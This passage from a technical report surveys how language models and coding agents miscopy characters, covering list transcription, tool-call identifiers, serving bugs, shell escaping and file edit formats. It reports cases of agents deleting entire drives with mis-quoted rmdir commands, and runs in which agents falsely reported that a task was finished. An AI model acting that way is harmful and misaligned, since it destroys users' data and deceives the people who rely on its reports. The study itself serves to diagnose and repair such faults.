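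They trained pairs of models that differed only in the encoding, first on general text and then on copying strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. These are the percentages of nested strings that the largest pair, with 1.4 billion parameters, copied exactly:

| Approximate length | RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.6 | 100.0 |
| 2,000 | 8.7 | 98.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.0 | 92.6 |
| 8,000 | 0.0 | 87.3 |

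The new encoding did not seem to harm other abilities at this size. The 2D-RoPE model scored 46.8 percent on a set of common-sense tests, and the RoPE model scored 45.9 percent. More training text greatly improved copying. A 2D-RoPE model of about half the size copied all the nested strings of about 8,000 symbols after training on 100 billion tokens of general text, while one trained on 15 billion tokens copied only 10.9 percent of them. Wen and colleagues also show 2D-RoPE beating the large commercial models, but the comparison is uneven because their model had special training in copying.

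The grid doesn't help when the text has no line breaks. A proposed variant for such text learns where rows should begin. In a small test, it copied well when an asterisk replaced the line break.

Guo and colleagues' solution measures the distance from the start of the string, or from the start of the copy, using counters that repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps. Position 40 gives the remainders 0, 5, 7 and 1, and that combination does not recur until 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 steps later. The model can therefore match positions by their remainders and ignore the letters.

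Two-layer models with this encoding, trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, made no errors at any tested length in that range. Between 2,008 and 5,000 letters, they copied at least 98 percent of each type of string on average. At 5,008 letters, accuracy on random strings was below 1 percent. This drop just past 5,005 letters is strong evidence that the models were using the clocks.

### Lists of decimals in code

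Real data is rarely as regular as a row of b's, but long lists cause trouble even when the items have nothing in common. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, gave 11 open models lists of decimals such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. The models had to write Python code that contained every number. One prompt asked for a variable for each number, and the other also asked the program to add them up. For each prompt and length there were 1,100 runs:

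| Numbers in the list | Perfect runs, variables only | Perfect runs, with sum | Average share of numbers copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 485 | 424 | 63.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 15.7% |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 7.1% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best of the 11 models, copied all 100 numbers in every run. With 500 numbers, its best run contained 271 of them, and 56.5 percent of all runs at this length contained none.

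Truncation may explain part of this result, rather than a failure to copy. Haque and colleagues had no record of how long the raw outputs were, so they couldn't determine whether a limit on output length had cut them off. The best runs cluster at a little over half the list, which suggests such a limit, though a model might also end a long, monotonous answer early. With digits in groups of three, each number takes 11 tokens, so 500 numbers take about 5,500 tokens, not counting any code around them. If the software also shortened the input, some models never received the whole list.

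The check only looked for each number somewhere in the output. It counted a rounded number as missing but ignored extra numbers and numbers in the wrong order, so a "perfect" run could still contain mistakes. The models tested are also well behind the best current ones, and the test doesn't show how those would do.

For a user, the cause of the error matters less than whether anyone notices it. If the code adds up 500 variables and 200 of them were never defined, Python stops with an error, but if the code only defines variables and ends after the 300th, it runs normally without showing that the rest are missing. Having the program read the numbers from a file avoids this risk because the model doesn't have to write them out.

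### How small error rates add up

A model can be very accurate on each item and still get most long lists wrong. The chances for the items multiply, just as they do for the tokens in a string. If every item has the same chance *q* and errors are independent, then for *N* items:

probability that the whole list is right = *q*ᴺ

| Chance per item | 100 items | 500 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
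| 0.99 | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

To copy 500 items without a mistake 99 percent of the time, a model needs a per-item accuracy *q* of about 0.99998, or one error in 50,000 items. The same arithmetic applies if a model rewrites a document several times, since each pass is another chance to make an error.

The assumption of independence is often wrong, as the results of Haque and colleagues show. The table below takes the average share of numbers that each of three models copied from lists of 100 and uses it as *q* to predict the share of perfect runs:

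| Model | Average share copied | Predicted perfect runs | Actual perfect runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 72% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 73% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 7% | 94.5% |

The formula works quite well for Llama 3.3 but fails badly for DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's runs were perfect, but the few bad ones lost about half the list on average. Its errors came in clusters, as would happen if a model lost its place or stopped early. A low average error rate can therefore hide occasional large failures. Checking a few items from each list would catch most of these but miss some small errors.

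The chance of copying each item correctly also changes with the length of the list. The smaller model gpt-oss-20b copied lists of 100 numbers perfectly 99 percent of the time, which implies a *q* of 0.9999. At that rate it should have copied 97 percent of the lists of 300 perfectly, but it copied none of them perfectly and on average got only 53 percent of the numbers. Whether the model or an output limit caused this, success on short lists did not predict success on longer ones. Wen and colleagues add that *q* depends on the content, because an item is harder to copy when its surroundings occur elsewhere in the list.

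### Wrong identifiers in tool calls

Models can also miscopy short strings, and the consequences are more direct when a model acts as an agent, using tools to do things such as run commands or edit files. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the details of the request. These details often include an identifier, a string that names exactly one thing, such as an account number or a file path.

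*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, October 2026), a study of agents, describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent software Codex, had to submit the bibliography of a research review. One of its lookups returned the correct identifier, `cites_filtered_v3`, but the agent then submitted `cset_filtered_61` instead, and the test system blocked the action.

The wrong identifier looks like a blend, with the middle of the correct one and the ending of the review's identifier, rev_cutoff_61. But Lin and colleagues print only two of the agent's five lookups, so it may also have come from another record. In a real system, a nonexistent identifier would normally produce an error message, but one belonging to another bibliography could cause the wrong document to be sent without warning.

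In another of their examples, the same model put a change number, CHG-DIAG-013, in a field that required a service name, admin-api. The model had copied every character of the change number correctly, so a check for copying errors would have missed the mistake.

Lin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, but their overall results limit how common such errors can be. In tasks with a single action, GPT-5.6 in Codex succeeded 97.2 percent of the time when it gathered all the required information before acting, so wrong identifiers can have caused failures in at most 2.8 percent of those attempts. Under the same condition, Claude Opus 5 never failed, while the worst of the ten combinations of model and software, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed 16.7 percent of the time. Acting before gathering all the required information was much more common, happening in 37 to 67 percent of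 the runs in which an agent acted.

Other studies count wrong web addresses. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) covers agents that had to find a particular item on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and submit its address. When allowed up to ten tool calls, four models submitted addresses that don't exist in 1.8 to 6.5 percent of runs and malformed ones in 0.2 to 3.8 percent. In 26 to 39 percent of runs, they submitted a real address for the wrong item, which a test for broken links would not catch.

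Many of the nonexistent addresses were probably guesses. Gemini 3 Flash submitted a nonexistent address in 20.8 percent of runs when it could make only one tool call, compared with 6.5 percent when it could make ten.

Rates for citations are similar or higher. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 16.0 percent of the web addresses that GPT-5.1 cited did not lead to a page, compared with 6.1 percent for Gemini and 4.9 percent for Claude. All three rates fell below 1 percent when the models could use a link-checking tool. These figures also mix invented addresses with miscopied ones, so they are a poor estimate of how often a model miscopies an address in its input.

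An agent can also introduce errors when it passes on what a tool returned. Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* describes an AI travel agent that received flight data and had to present it to the user. Such a system can change departure times, shorten names or drop rows without producing an error message.

A wrong value early in a task often leads to a wrong result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced one detail in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value in a valid format. When the calls went through without an error, agents failed 186 of the 277 tasks they had solved without the change. Across the whole experiment, the change turned 286 correct results into wrong ones, and in 157 of these cases the agent never repeated the call with the right value.

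## Characters changed by serving systems and tool connections

A wrong character can reach the user even when the model computes the right probabilities. Other software picks each token, turns it into text and passes the text to the program that will use it. Any of these steps can introduce errors that look like the model's own.

### Faults in choosing a token

Claude's serving software uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. In the earlier example of copying "2.5 mg", the most likely token is the decimal point. If a fault removes it before the draw, the software has a 73 percent chance of drawing the digit 5, which produces "25", and a 27 percent chance of drawing a space. At temperature zero, it writes "25" every time.

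Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a 2025 fault of this kind to TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, which are one of several types of hardware that run Claude. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the most likely token could differ between operations. The engineers added a workaround.

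On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a worse bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools changed the outcome.

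The compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic rolled back the code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4, although engineers could not reproduce the fault there. Anthropic then switched to an exact method.

A separate error with more visible effects began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who wrote in English might find the Thai greeting สวัสดี in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic undid the change.

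Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. A third bug, which sent requests to the wrong type of server, was active at the same time and affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random variation. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

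Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, and it said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. The character test can catch Thai in an English answer but is unlikely to catch a missing decimal point, because "25 mg" contains no unusual characters.

OpenAI found a similar fault in its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the model's choice of tokens so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. In one example, an explanation of some code changes from English to Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. The investigation also found that OpenAI's software had been adding two line breaks around the description of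 tools in the model's input, but the engineers concluded that these did no harm.

### A stray character in DeepSeek V3.1

In August 2025, users of V3.1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, began to find the character 极 ("extreme") in text where it made no sense. They reported, for example, that `time.Second`, which means a duration of one second in the programming language Go, became `time.Se极`. Go allows Chinese characters in names, but the program won't compile because `time.Se极` doesn't exist, so a programmer will notice the error and can fix it in seconds.

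When the same character, 极, is inserted into a file path, the mistake can go unnoticed because an agent that creates a file under the wrong name gets no error. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a user of the AI code editor Cursor reported that 极 often appeared in file paths when the model edited an existing file, which made the editor unusable for that person.

DeepSeek released a new version, V3.1-Terminus, on September 22. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) promised "no more random chars", but in the description published with the model, it mentioned only "reducing" the number of abnormal characters.

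Neither text gives a cause. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the ‘Extreme’ Token* reports that the fault appeared on several companies' services as well as DeepSeek's own, and that the stray token could be 极, its traditional form 極 or the English word "extreme". A misconfigured server at one company would not explain the spread, and a damaged entry for one token would not explain all three. The model is therefore a more likely cause than the servers, although the services may have shared some software. Some users suggested a prompt that forbids a pattern ending in an ellipsis. This would make sense if the model had learned the pattern from placeholders in its training text, but that is a guess.

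Similar cases from 2026 are also unexplained. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, users of OpenAI's models reported that the output contained Chinese lottery advertising, in one case in place of a tool call. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that they could see the characters. GLM-5 models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI produced garbled text and rare characters, which *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* links to heavy load on the company's systems. A user who sees only the output can't tell whether the serving system or the model caused the error.

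### Tokens a model cannot repeat

Some wrong output comes from a mismatch between the tokenizer and the model. Developers set the tokenizer's vocabulary before they train the model, often using text that differs from the model's training data. A string may be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but almost absent from the training data. The model then learns very little about this token and can't reliably repeat it. Researchers call these anomalous or glitch tokens.

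Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a search for anomalous tokens in two DeepSeek models with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The test is to tell the model to repeat a string and nothing else, then give it a single token. The models responded to " Nameeee", with a space at the start, as if it were an emoji or a mathematical expression.

If a model doesn't recognize a token it has to copy, it may replace the whole string with something unrelated. Adding a character next to the string can prevent this by changing how the string splits into tokens. For the same reason, a test that puts the string in quotation marks can miss an anomalous token. These tokens are rare in ordinary prose, and a list of them applies only to models with the same tokenizer.

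### From a tool call to a program

When an agent runs a command, even correct model output must pass through other software before it takes effect. The harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, passes the command to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. The shell then starts the requested program. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into five steps, each of which interprets the text again.

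Quotation marks and backslashes are especially easy to lose as text passes between programs. Most of these programs treat a quotation mark as the start or end of a piece of text, and a backslash often means that the next character is literal. Adding characters to protect others in this way is called escaping. A program that interprets these marks usually removes them, so a command that passes through several programs needs the right escaping for each.

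Suppose an agent on Windows has to print the customer number 0045 with Node, a program that runs JavaScript. It writes the command `node -e 'console.log("0045")'`, which is correct for PowerShell, the Windows shell it is using:

| Step | What happens | JavaScript after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The harness extracts the command from the model's output | `console.log("0045")` |
| Wrapper | The harness starts PowerShell and passes on the command | `console.log("0045")` |
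| Shell | PowerShell removes the single quotes around the JavaScript | `console.log("0045")` |
| Hand-over | PowerShell 5.1 leaves the inner quotes unprotected, and Node's startup code removes them | `console.log(0045)` |
| Program | Node runs the JavaScript | prints 37 |

Without its quotation marks, 0045 is a number instead of text. An old JavaScript rule treats a number like this, with a leading zero, as base 8, so 0045 becomes 37. Node reports success even though the value is wrong. In an example from Yang and colleagues, `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. This causes an error because nothing called `test` exists, but the message makes it look as though the model forgot the quotation marks.

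Backslashes can disappear in a similar way. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs Bash commands on Windows through Git Bash, which can merge two backslashes into one. When this happens, the Python string `"C:\\new"` arrives as `"C:\new"`. Python interprets `\n` as a line break, so printing the string puts "C:" on one line and "ew" on the next.

Another fault is re-expansion, in which a program treats literal text as an instruction. Windows batch files replace `%PATH%` with a list of folders, and interactive Bash can replace an exclamation mark and the letters after it with an earlier command. Commands may also be cut short. Git Bash cuts a quoted argument after 8,186 units (roughly characters), and the older Windows shell cmd.exe ends a command at the first line break. Sometimes an argument disappears or splits in two at a space.

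Connections that don't use a shell can change text too. Yang and colleagues tested 22 servers that connect models to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and 10 of them changed at least one test input. A server for fetching web pages turned a backslash in an address into a slash and reported success. On Windows, a file server asked to create a file named `a:b` also reported success, but it had written the data into a hidden part of a file named `a`.

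### Escaping for the wrong layer

A model can compensate for a layer of interpretation if it knows the layer is there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, tested this on 56 short tasks in Bash, the usual shell on Linux. One task was to create a file containing exactly this text, over two lines:

```
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
```

If a model puts this text in double quotes, Bash runs `date` and `pwd` as commands and inserts their results. The model has to escape the text so that Bash does not change it.

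Li and colleagues ran each model's commands directly and then ran the same commands through an extra layer of double quotes, as can happen when one computer sends a command to another. In a separate condition, they told the model about the extra layer in one sentence and had it write new commands. These are the success rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with the amount of thinking left at its default:

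| | Run directly | Run through the extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model not told about the layer | 94.6% | 30.4% |
| Model told about the layer | 55.4% | 91.1% |

The extra layer broke most of the commands, but the model did almost as well as before once it was told about the layer. When the model escaped for a layer that wasn't there, the result was 55.4 percent, so adding more backslashes just in case would not work.

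Across eight model configurations, the extra layer lowered the success rate of unchanged commands by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. When the models knew about the layer, six configurations recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points and the other two recovered nothing. At their best settings, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 solved all 56 tasks with the extra layer. The strongest models can therefore handle the layer when they know about it, but some harnesses add layers that aren't mentioned in the model's instructions.

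A program's exit code, the number it returns to report success or failure, is a poor check for these errors. Between 23.4 and 47.0 percent of the failed runs returned zero, the code for success.

### Deleted drives

The most destructive cases on record involve a command for deleting a folder on Windows. In February 2026, Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, reported that a Codex user had lost the contents of a drive when the agent tried to clean up some temporary folders. Agents have written such commands in this form:

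`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\project\temp\""`

The backslash before the second quotation mark is meant to escape it, as it would in Bash. PowerShell escapes with a backtick instead, so it ends the quoted text at the second quotation mark. `rmdir` then receives a lone backslash as the folder to delete, which on Windows means the top level of the current drive. The `/s /q` options make it delete everything below that level without asking.

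A Cursor user had a similar experience in June 2026, described in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. The agent moved a folder to another drive as requested, then tried to delete the empty original. The user lost about 200 gigabytes of data and had to reinstall Windows. In July, according to *Agent Shell*, another Cursor agent set off about 210,000 file deletions in 40 seconds while removing a temporary folder. The command returned an error code, which the agent took to mean that the cleanup had failed. Cursor's staff told both users they knew about the problem.

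Whether these are model errors depends on the definition. Yang and colleagues count a command as the model's mistake if it is wrong for the shell named in the tool's description. By that definition, a model that uses Bash escaping in PowerShell has made an error if the description named PowerShell. The harness also ran the commands without asking for confirmation.

### Changed calls in everyday use

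Bug reports give some idea of how often commands go wrong, though they leave out faults that nobody noticed. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) covers more than 3,800 bug reports for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and 25 percent of them concerned running commands.

In an October 2026 study, Yang and colleagues also looked for silent changes. They collected 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made on Windows during 11 weeks of ordinary work by six developers at one company. Rerunning the commands could have done damage, so they sent each one along its original path to a harmless program that only recorded what arrived. They then compared the text sent with the text that arrived, using the receiving program's rules, because different texts can have the same meaning.

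They concentrated on "exposed" calls, which contain something that the path might change. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a pair of backslashes or a heredoc (an embedded block of text), or is at least 1,000 characters long. A PowerShell call is exposed if it passes another program a fixed argument that is empty or contains a double quote, a backslash or a space.

| | Exposed calls | Changed | Share |
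|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Claude Code and Codex, PowerShell | 4,491 | 297 | 6.6% |
| Total | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

The 12.0 percent is therefore a share of the risky Bash calls. About 2.5 percent of all 47,828 calls changed. The rate was 67 percent for Bash calls with a pair of backslashes and 100 percent for those of 8,000 characters or more. These figures are a lower bound because the test used the shortest version of Claude Code's wrapper, and some sessions had longer versions that cut more commands.

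Before the researchers installed their repair, 663 calls ran with merged backslashes, and 535 of them (80.7 percent) carried out the wrong action without reporting an error. The test also showed that 11 calls from before the repair had been cut short, and all of these failed with an error message.

The rates depend heavily on the setting. In the Windows sessions of two outside developers, only 7 of 657 exposed calls changed. On Linux, all 161,214 Codex calls from outside developers arrived as written. However, harnesses that type commands into an interactive shell, or split and rejoin them, did change some calls on Linux. Each of the ten harnesses in the study changed at least one call on Windows or Linux.

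When a changed call produces an error, the error tends to be attributed to the model. Yang and colleagues gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B the logs of 102 failed calls and asked what had gone wrong. It attributed 97 (95.1 percent) to the agent's model, but human reviewers and evidence from test runs showed that the path between the model and the program had caused 56. The logs contain the command as the model wrote it and the error that came back, but not the text that the program received. When questioned in two other ways, the judge identified about half of the failures caused by the path, but wrongly attributed 20 of the other 46 to it.

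These 102 calls were a sample of failures with error messages, so the percentages don't apply to agent failures in general. In the full collection, 426 calls ended in a Bash or Python parse error, and the researchers used their method to attribute 306 of these to the path.

The misleading error also causes more work, because the agent starts to rewrite a correct command. Agents recovered from 162 of the 306 failures by retrying, which took two to eight steps. In a separate test, 13 models had to save a change to a project with a message containing quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but the PowerShell path altered it, and only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent wrongly reported that it had finished the task.

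### Repairing the path

Yang and colleagues' repair, INTACT, sends the command in a way that keeps the faulty step from interpreting it. For Claude Code on Windows, it saves the command in a file and gives Bash a short instruction to run that file. The wrapper handles only the short instruction, so it can't merge the command's backslashes or cut off the command's end.

For PowerShell, INTACT adds the escaping that the receiving program will remove. In the customer number example, it passes on `console.log(\"0045\")`, and Node's startup code turns this back into `console.log("0045")`. If a route also damages the command before PowerShell interprets it, INTACT encodes the whole command in a form without quotation marks. Some commands, such as multi-line commands under cmd.exe, have no safe route. INTACT refuses to run these and reports the reason to the agent, so they no longer fail silently.

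To measure how much the repair recovers, the researchers wrote pairs of tasks that differed in a single string, chosen so that the path would damage only one of them. They found 173 cases in which the harmless version succeeded and the other failed after a changed call. When they replayed the same actions with the repair, 137 (79.2 percent) succeeded. The repair fixed none of 187 failures without a changed call, which is good evidence that it acts only on the path. Of the 36 cases it didn't recover, 22 failed at an unchanged step, and in 12 the agent had already given up after a misleading error.

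A path can also contain more than one fault. One PowerShell path damaged commands at two steps, causing 69 failures. Repairing only the earlier step fixed 31 of them, and the other 38 became visible only after that repair. Repairing both steps fixed all 69.

Describing the path to the model worked much worse here than in the test by Li and colleagues. With the description, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 36 tasks instead of 50, partly because it started joining commands with a symbol that PowerShell 5.1 rejects. The model is older and weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, and two of the eight configurations that Li and colleagues tested didn't benefit from a description either. A repair in the harness doesn't depend on the model's skill.

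In the developers' daily work, INTACT rerouted 3,577 calls, including 227 that would otherwise have changed. All those that ran arrived as written, and the median delay was 4 milliseconds. But INTACT delivers whatever the model wrote, so a command with the wrong escaping could still delete a drive. Preventing that requires checking the command before it runs.

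## Writing and editing source code

One wrong character can change what a program does, but source code goes through more automatic checks than most other text. The harm from a character error depends largely on whether one of those checks catches it.

### What the parser and the tests catch

Before a program runs, a parser checks that its text follows the grammar of the programming language. Developers also write tests, which run parts of the program and compare the results with the expected ones. Here are four possible errors in the Python code of an online shop:

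| Intended | Written | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| `return total` | `retrun total` | the parser, before the program starts |
| `total >= 50` | `total > 50` | a test with an order of exactly 50 |
| `DAY = 86400` | `DAY = 84600` | nothing, unless a test depends on the value |
| `^\d+\.\d+$` | `^\d+.\d+$` | nothing, unless a test tries a price like 12x50 |

A day has 86,400 seconds. If two digits are swapped to give 84,600, a login that should last a day ends half an hour early, and probably nobody will find out why. The last row is a search pattern for prices such as 12.50. The backslash makes the dot match only a dot. Without it, the dot matches any character, so the pattern also accepts 12x50. Tests that check that the pattern accepts 12.50 and rejects "abc" would still pass.

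When some errors are caught depends on the programming language. Python reports a misspelled variable only when it reaches that line, while Rust rejects the whole program at compile time. Other errors get past the parser in any language, such as the name of a real but wrong package, or a list with missing constants, as in the transcription test of Haque and colleagues.

### Five ways to edit a file

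When an agent changes an existing file, it has to specify the new text and where to put it. Suppose it reads this file of delivery prices and wants to raise the medium price to 7:

```
SMALL = 4
MEDIUM = 6
LARGE = 9
```

Before the edit arrives, a colleague adds the comment `# Prices in euros` at the top, which moves every line down by one. The outcome depends on the edit format:

| Format | What the agent writes | Result |
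|---|---|---|
| Whole file | all three lines, with the new price | The price is right, but the colleague's comment is gone |
| Search-and-replace | find `MEDIUM = 6`, put `MEDIUM = 7` | Correct |
| Unified diff | the old line marked with a minus, the new one with a plus, and the unchanged lines around them | Correct, because the software finds the same lines one line lower |
| Line numbers | replace line 2 with `MEDIUM = 7` | Wrong line replaced |
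| Hash-tagged lines | replace line `2:f1` with `MEDIUM = 7` | Refused, because line 2 now has a different tag |

The edit by line number produces this file:

```
# Prices in euros
MEDIUM = 7
MEDIUM = 6
LARGE = 9
```

Python accepts it. The medium price is still 6 because the later line overrides the earlier one, but the small price is missing, so the program fails only when a customer orders a small size.

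Hash-tagged lines are the newest of these formats. A hash is a short value computed from text. When the model reads a file, the harness puts a tag in front of each line, made up of the line number and a hash of two or three characters, as in `2:f1|MEDIUM = 6`. To edit the line, the model repeats the tag instead of the old text, and the harness checks that the tag still matches the line. The check doesn't catch every error. Two hexadecimal characters allow only 256 values, so a different line has the same hash about once in 256 cases. If the hash depends only on the text of the line, identical lines, such as two closing brackets, always have the same hash.

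Search-and-replace and diffs require the model to copy some of the old text. A wrong character in that copy usually makes the edit fail visibly, because the harness finds no match. But none of the five formats checks the new text. If the agent mistakenly writes `MEDIUM = 70`, any edit applied to the right line will put 70 in the file. Rewriting the whole file carries the most risk of unchecked errors, because the model has to copy every line that should stay the same and nothing compares the copy with the original.

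### Edits in the wrong place

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often each edit format puts a correct change in the wrong place. The benchmark has 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi first determined the correct final file, then expressed the change in several formats and altered the file's indentation or moved its lines, as might happen after an agent reads a file but before its edit arrives. An edit was a silent failure if the software accepted it and the final file was not the correct one.

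With unchanged files, all the formats in this table worked every time. These are the results after the changes:

| Format | Correct | Silently wrong | Silently wrong, edits with several parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace, exact | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Search-and-replace, fuzzy | 97.7% | 2.3% | 39.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% | 0% |
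| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% | 100% |

After a shift of one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1 percent of the files. Exact search-and-replace never changed the wrong place, but it rejected most edits because even a change in indentation prevents an exact match. Fuzzy matching uses the most similar text it can find, so it applied nearly all the single edits correctly. It did much worse on edits with several parts because each part contained less text to match. It also never rejected those edits, so its mistakes raised no errors.

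Althoubi also tested selecting a function by name and replacing all of it. Even in unchanged files, this replaced the wrong function 12.7 percent of the time, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

The low error rates of exact matching also depend on what the software does when it finds more than one match. Suppose a file contains the line `return None` five times and the agent has to change the fourth. Software that takes the first match will change the wrong function and report success. When Althoubi made the software take the first match, silent errors rose from zero to 2.0 percent for exact matching and 2.3 percent for matching that ignored spacing.

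Refusing an unclear match is safer than applying the edit anyway. If the software refuses a good edit, the agent gets an error message and can try again with more of the surrounding lines, but if it applies a bad one, the agent gets no message and builds its next steps on a damaged file. If each edit has a 2.3 percent chance of a silent error and the errors are independent, an agent that makes 30 such edits has about an even chance of at least one silent error.

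Althoubi's tool, Robust-Apply, follows this principle. It rejects very short search texts and accepts a match that is exact or differs only in spacing, if there is only one. Otherwise it looks for similar text and accepts the best candidate only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and at least 0.20 higher than that of the second best. For example, it would reject an edit whose top two candidates scored 0.95 and 0.93, because the scores are too close to determine which one the agent meant.

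Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials. The standard patch program caused it by applying part of a diff in the wrong place while allowing for small differences in the surrounding lines, so even diffs carry some risk when the settings are loose. However, Robust-Apply correctly applied only 51 percent of single edits to changed files, compared with 98 percent for fuzzy matching. Althoubi considers fuzzy matching reasonable where tests or a reviewer will catch a wrong edit.

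Althoubi changed the files on purpose, so these rates show how each format handles an outdated location, but not how often agents have one. Only nine edits in the test came from a real model, a Claude model, and all nine were valid. The pattern also appeared in 55 edits to a different codebase, where fuzzy matching was silently wrong 2.5 percent of the time and line numbers were silently wrong 100 percent of the time.

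A harness can also reject any edit to a file that has changed since the agent last read it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that includes a check for outdated reads. In the delivery example, such a check would have prevented the whole-file rewrite from overwriting the colleague's comment.

### Failed matches in practice

Sweep, a company that makes a coding agent for JetBrains editors, found that about 13 percent of its agent's search-and-replace edits failed in real use, compared with less than 1 percent of file reads and searches. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* attributes 77 percent of the failed edits to the text to be replaced not being in the file.

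One cause was invisible spaces. Claude models often put spaces on otherwise blank lines, and JetBrains editors delete them when saving a file. When Claude later tried to edit its own code, it copied the version with the spaces, which no longer matched the file. Sweep began deleting the spaces before inserting the code, and also from the conversation history sent to the model. The failure rate fell from 13 to 8 percent. These figures come from the vendor's own report, which gives no date or sample size, but the mechanism is easy to verify.

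An agent normally recovers from a failed match by reading the file again, which takes time and tokens, but sometimes it doesn't recover. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,000 runs in which two agents, each with four different models, tried to fix real bugs. In one run, an agent using the small model Devstral made 183 failed search-and-replace attempts on one file until it reached its spending limit. Other edits failed because the search text occurred several times, or did nothing because the old and new text were identical. Failed edits were more common with weaker models and in runs that didn't fix the bug.

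Can Bölük, a security researcher, developed hash-tagged lines to avoid these failures. His *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (February 2026) compares hash-tagged lines with search-and-replace and with the variant of diff that OpenAI's Codex uses. He put small bugs, such as a swapped operator, into files from React, a large JavaScript project, and had 16 models fix them. Each model attempted all 180 tasks three times.

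The diff format was the worst for nearly every model. Diffs from Grok 4 failed 50.7 percent of the time, and those from GLM-4.7 failed 46.2 percent of the time. Hash-tagged lines did at least as well as search-and-replace for most models, and weak models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7 percent of the tasks with diffs and 68.3 percent with hash-tagged lines.

Bölük attributes the failed diffs to unfamiliarity with the format, which OpenAI's models know and the others don't. A very safe format, as diffs were in Althoubi's test, can therefore still be a bad choice for a model that can't write it reliably.

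An independent test did not confirm the advantage of hash-tagged lines over search-and-replace. A developer who writes as nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, gave three models 20 tasks in each of three languages, with one attempt per task. Averaged over the models, they solved these shares:

| Language | Search-and-replace | Hash-tagged lines |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 83% | 68% |
| TypeScript | 80% | 80% |
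| Rust | 75% | 78% |

The difference in Python is nine tasks out of 60, and the two formats were run at different times, so this is weak evidence against the tags. nwyin also points out that Bölük's agent received reports of type errors, which it could use to correct itself. Together, the two tests suggest that hash-tagged lines help a model that is bad at the alternative but do little for other models.

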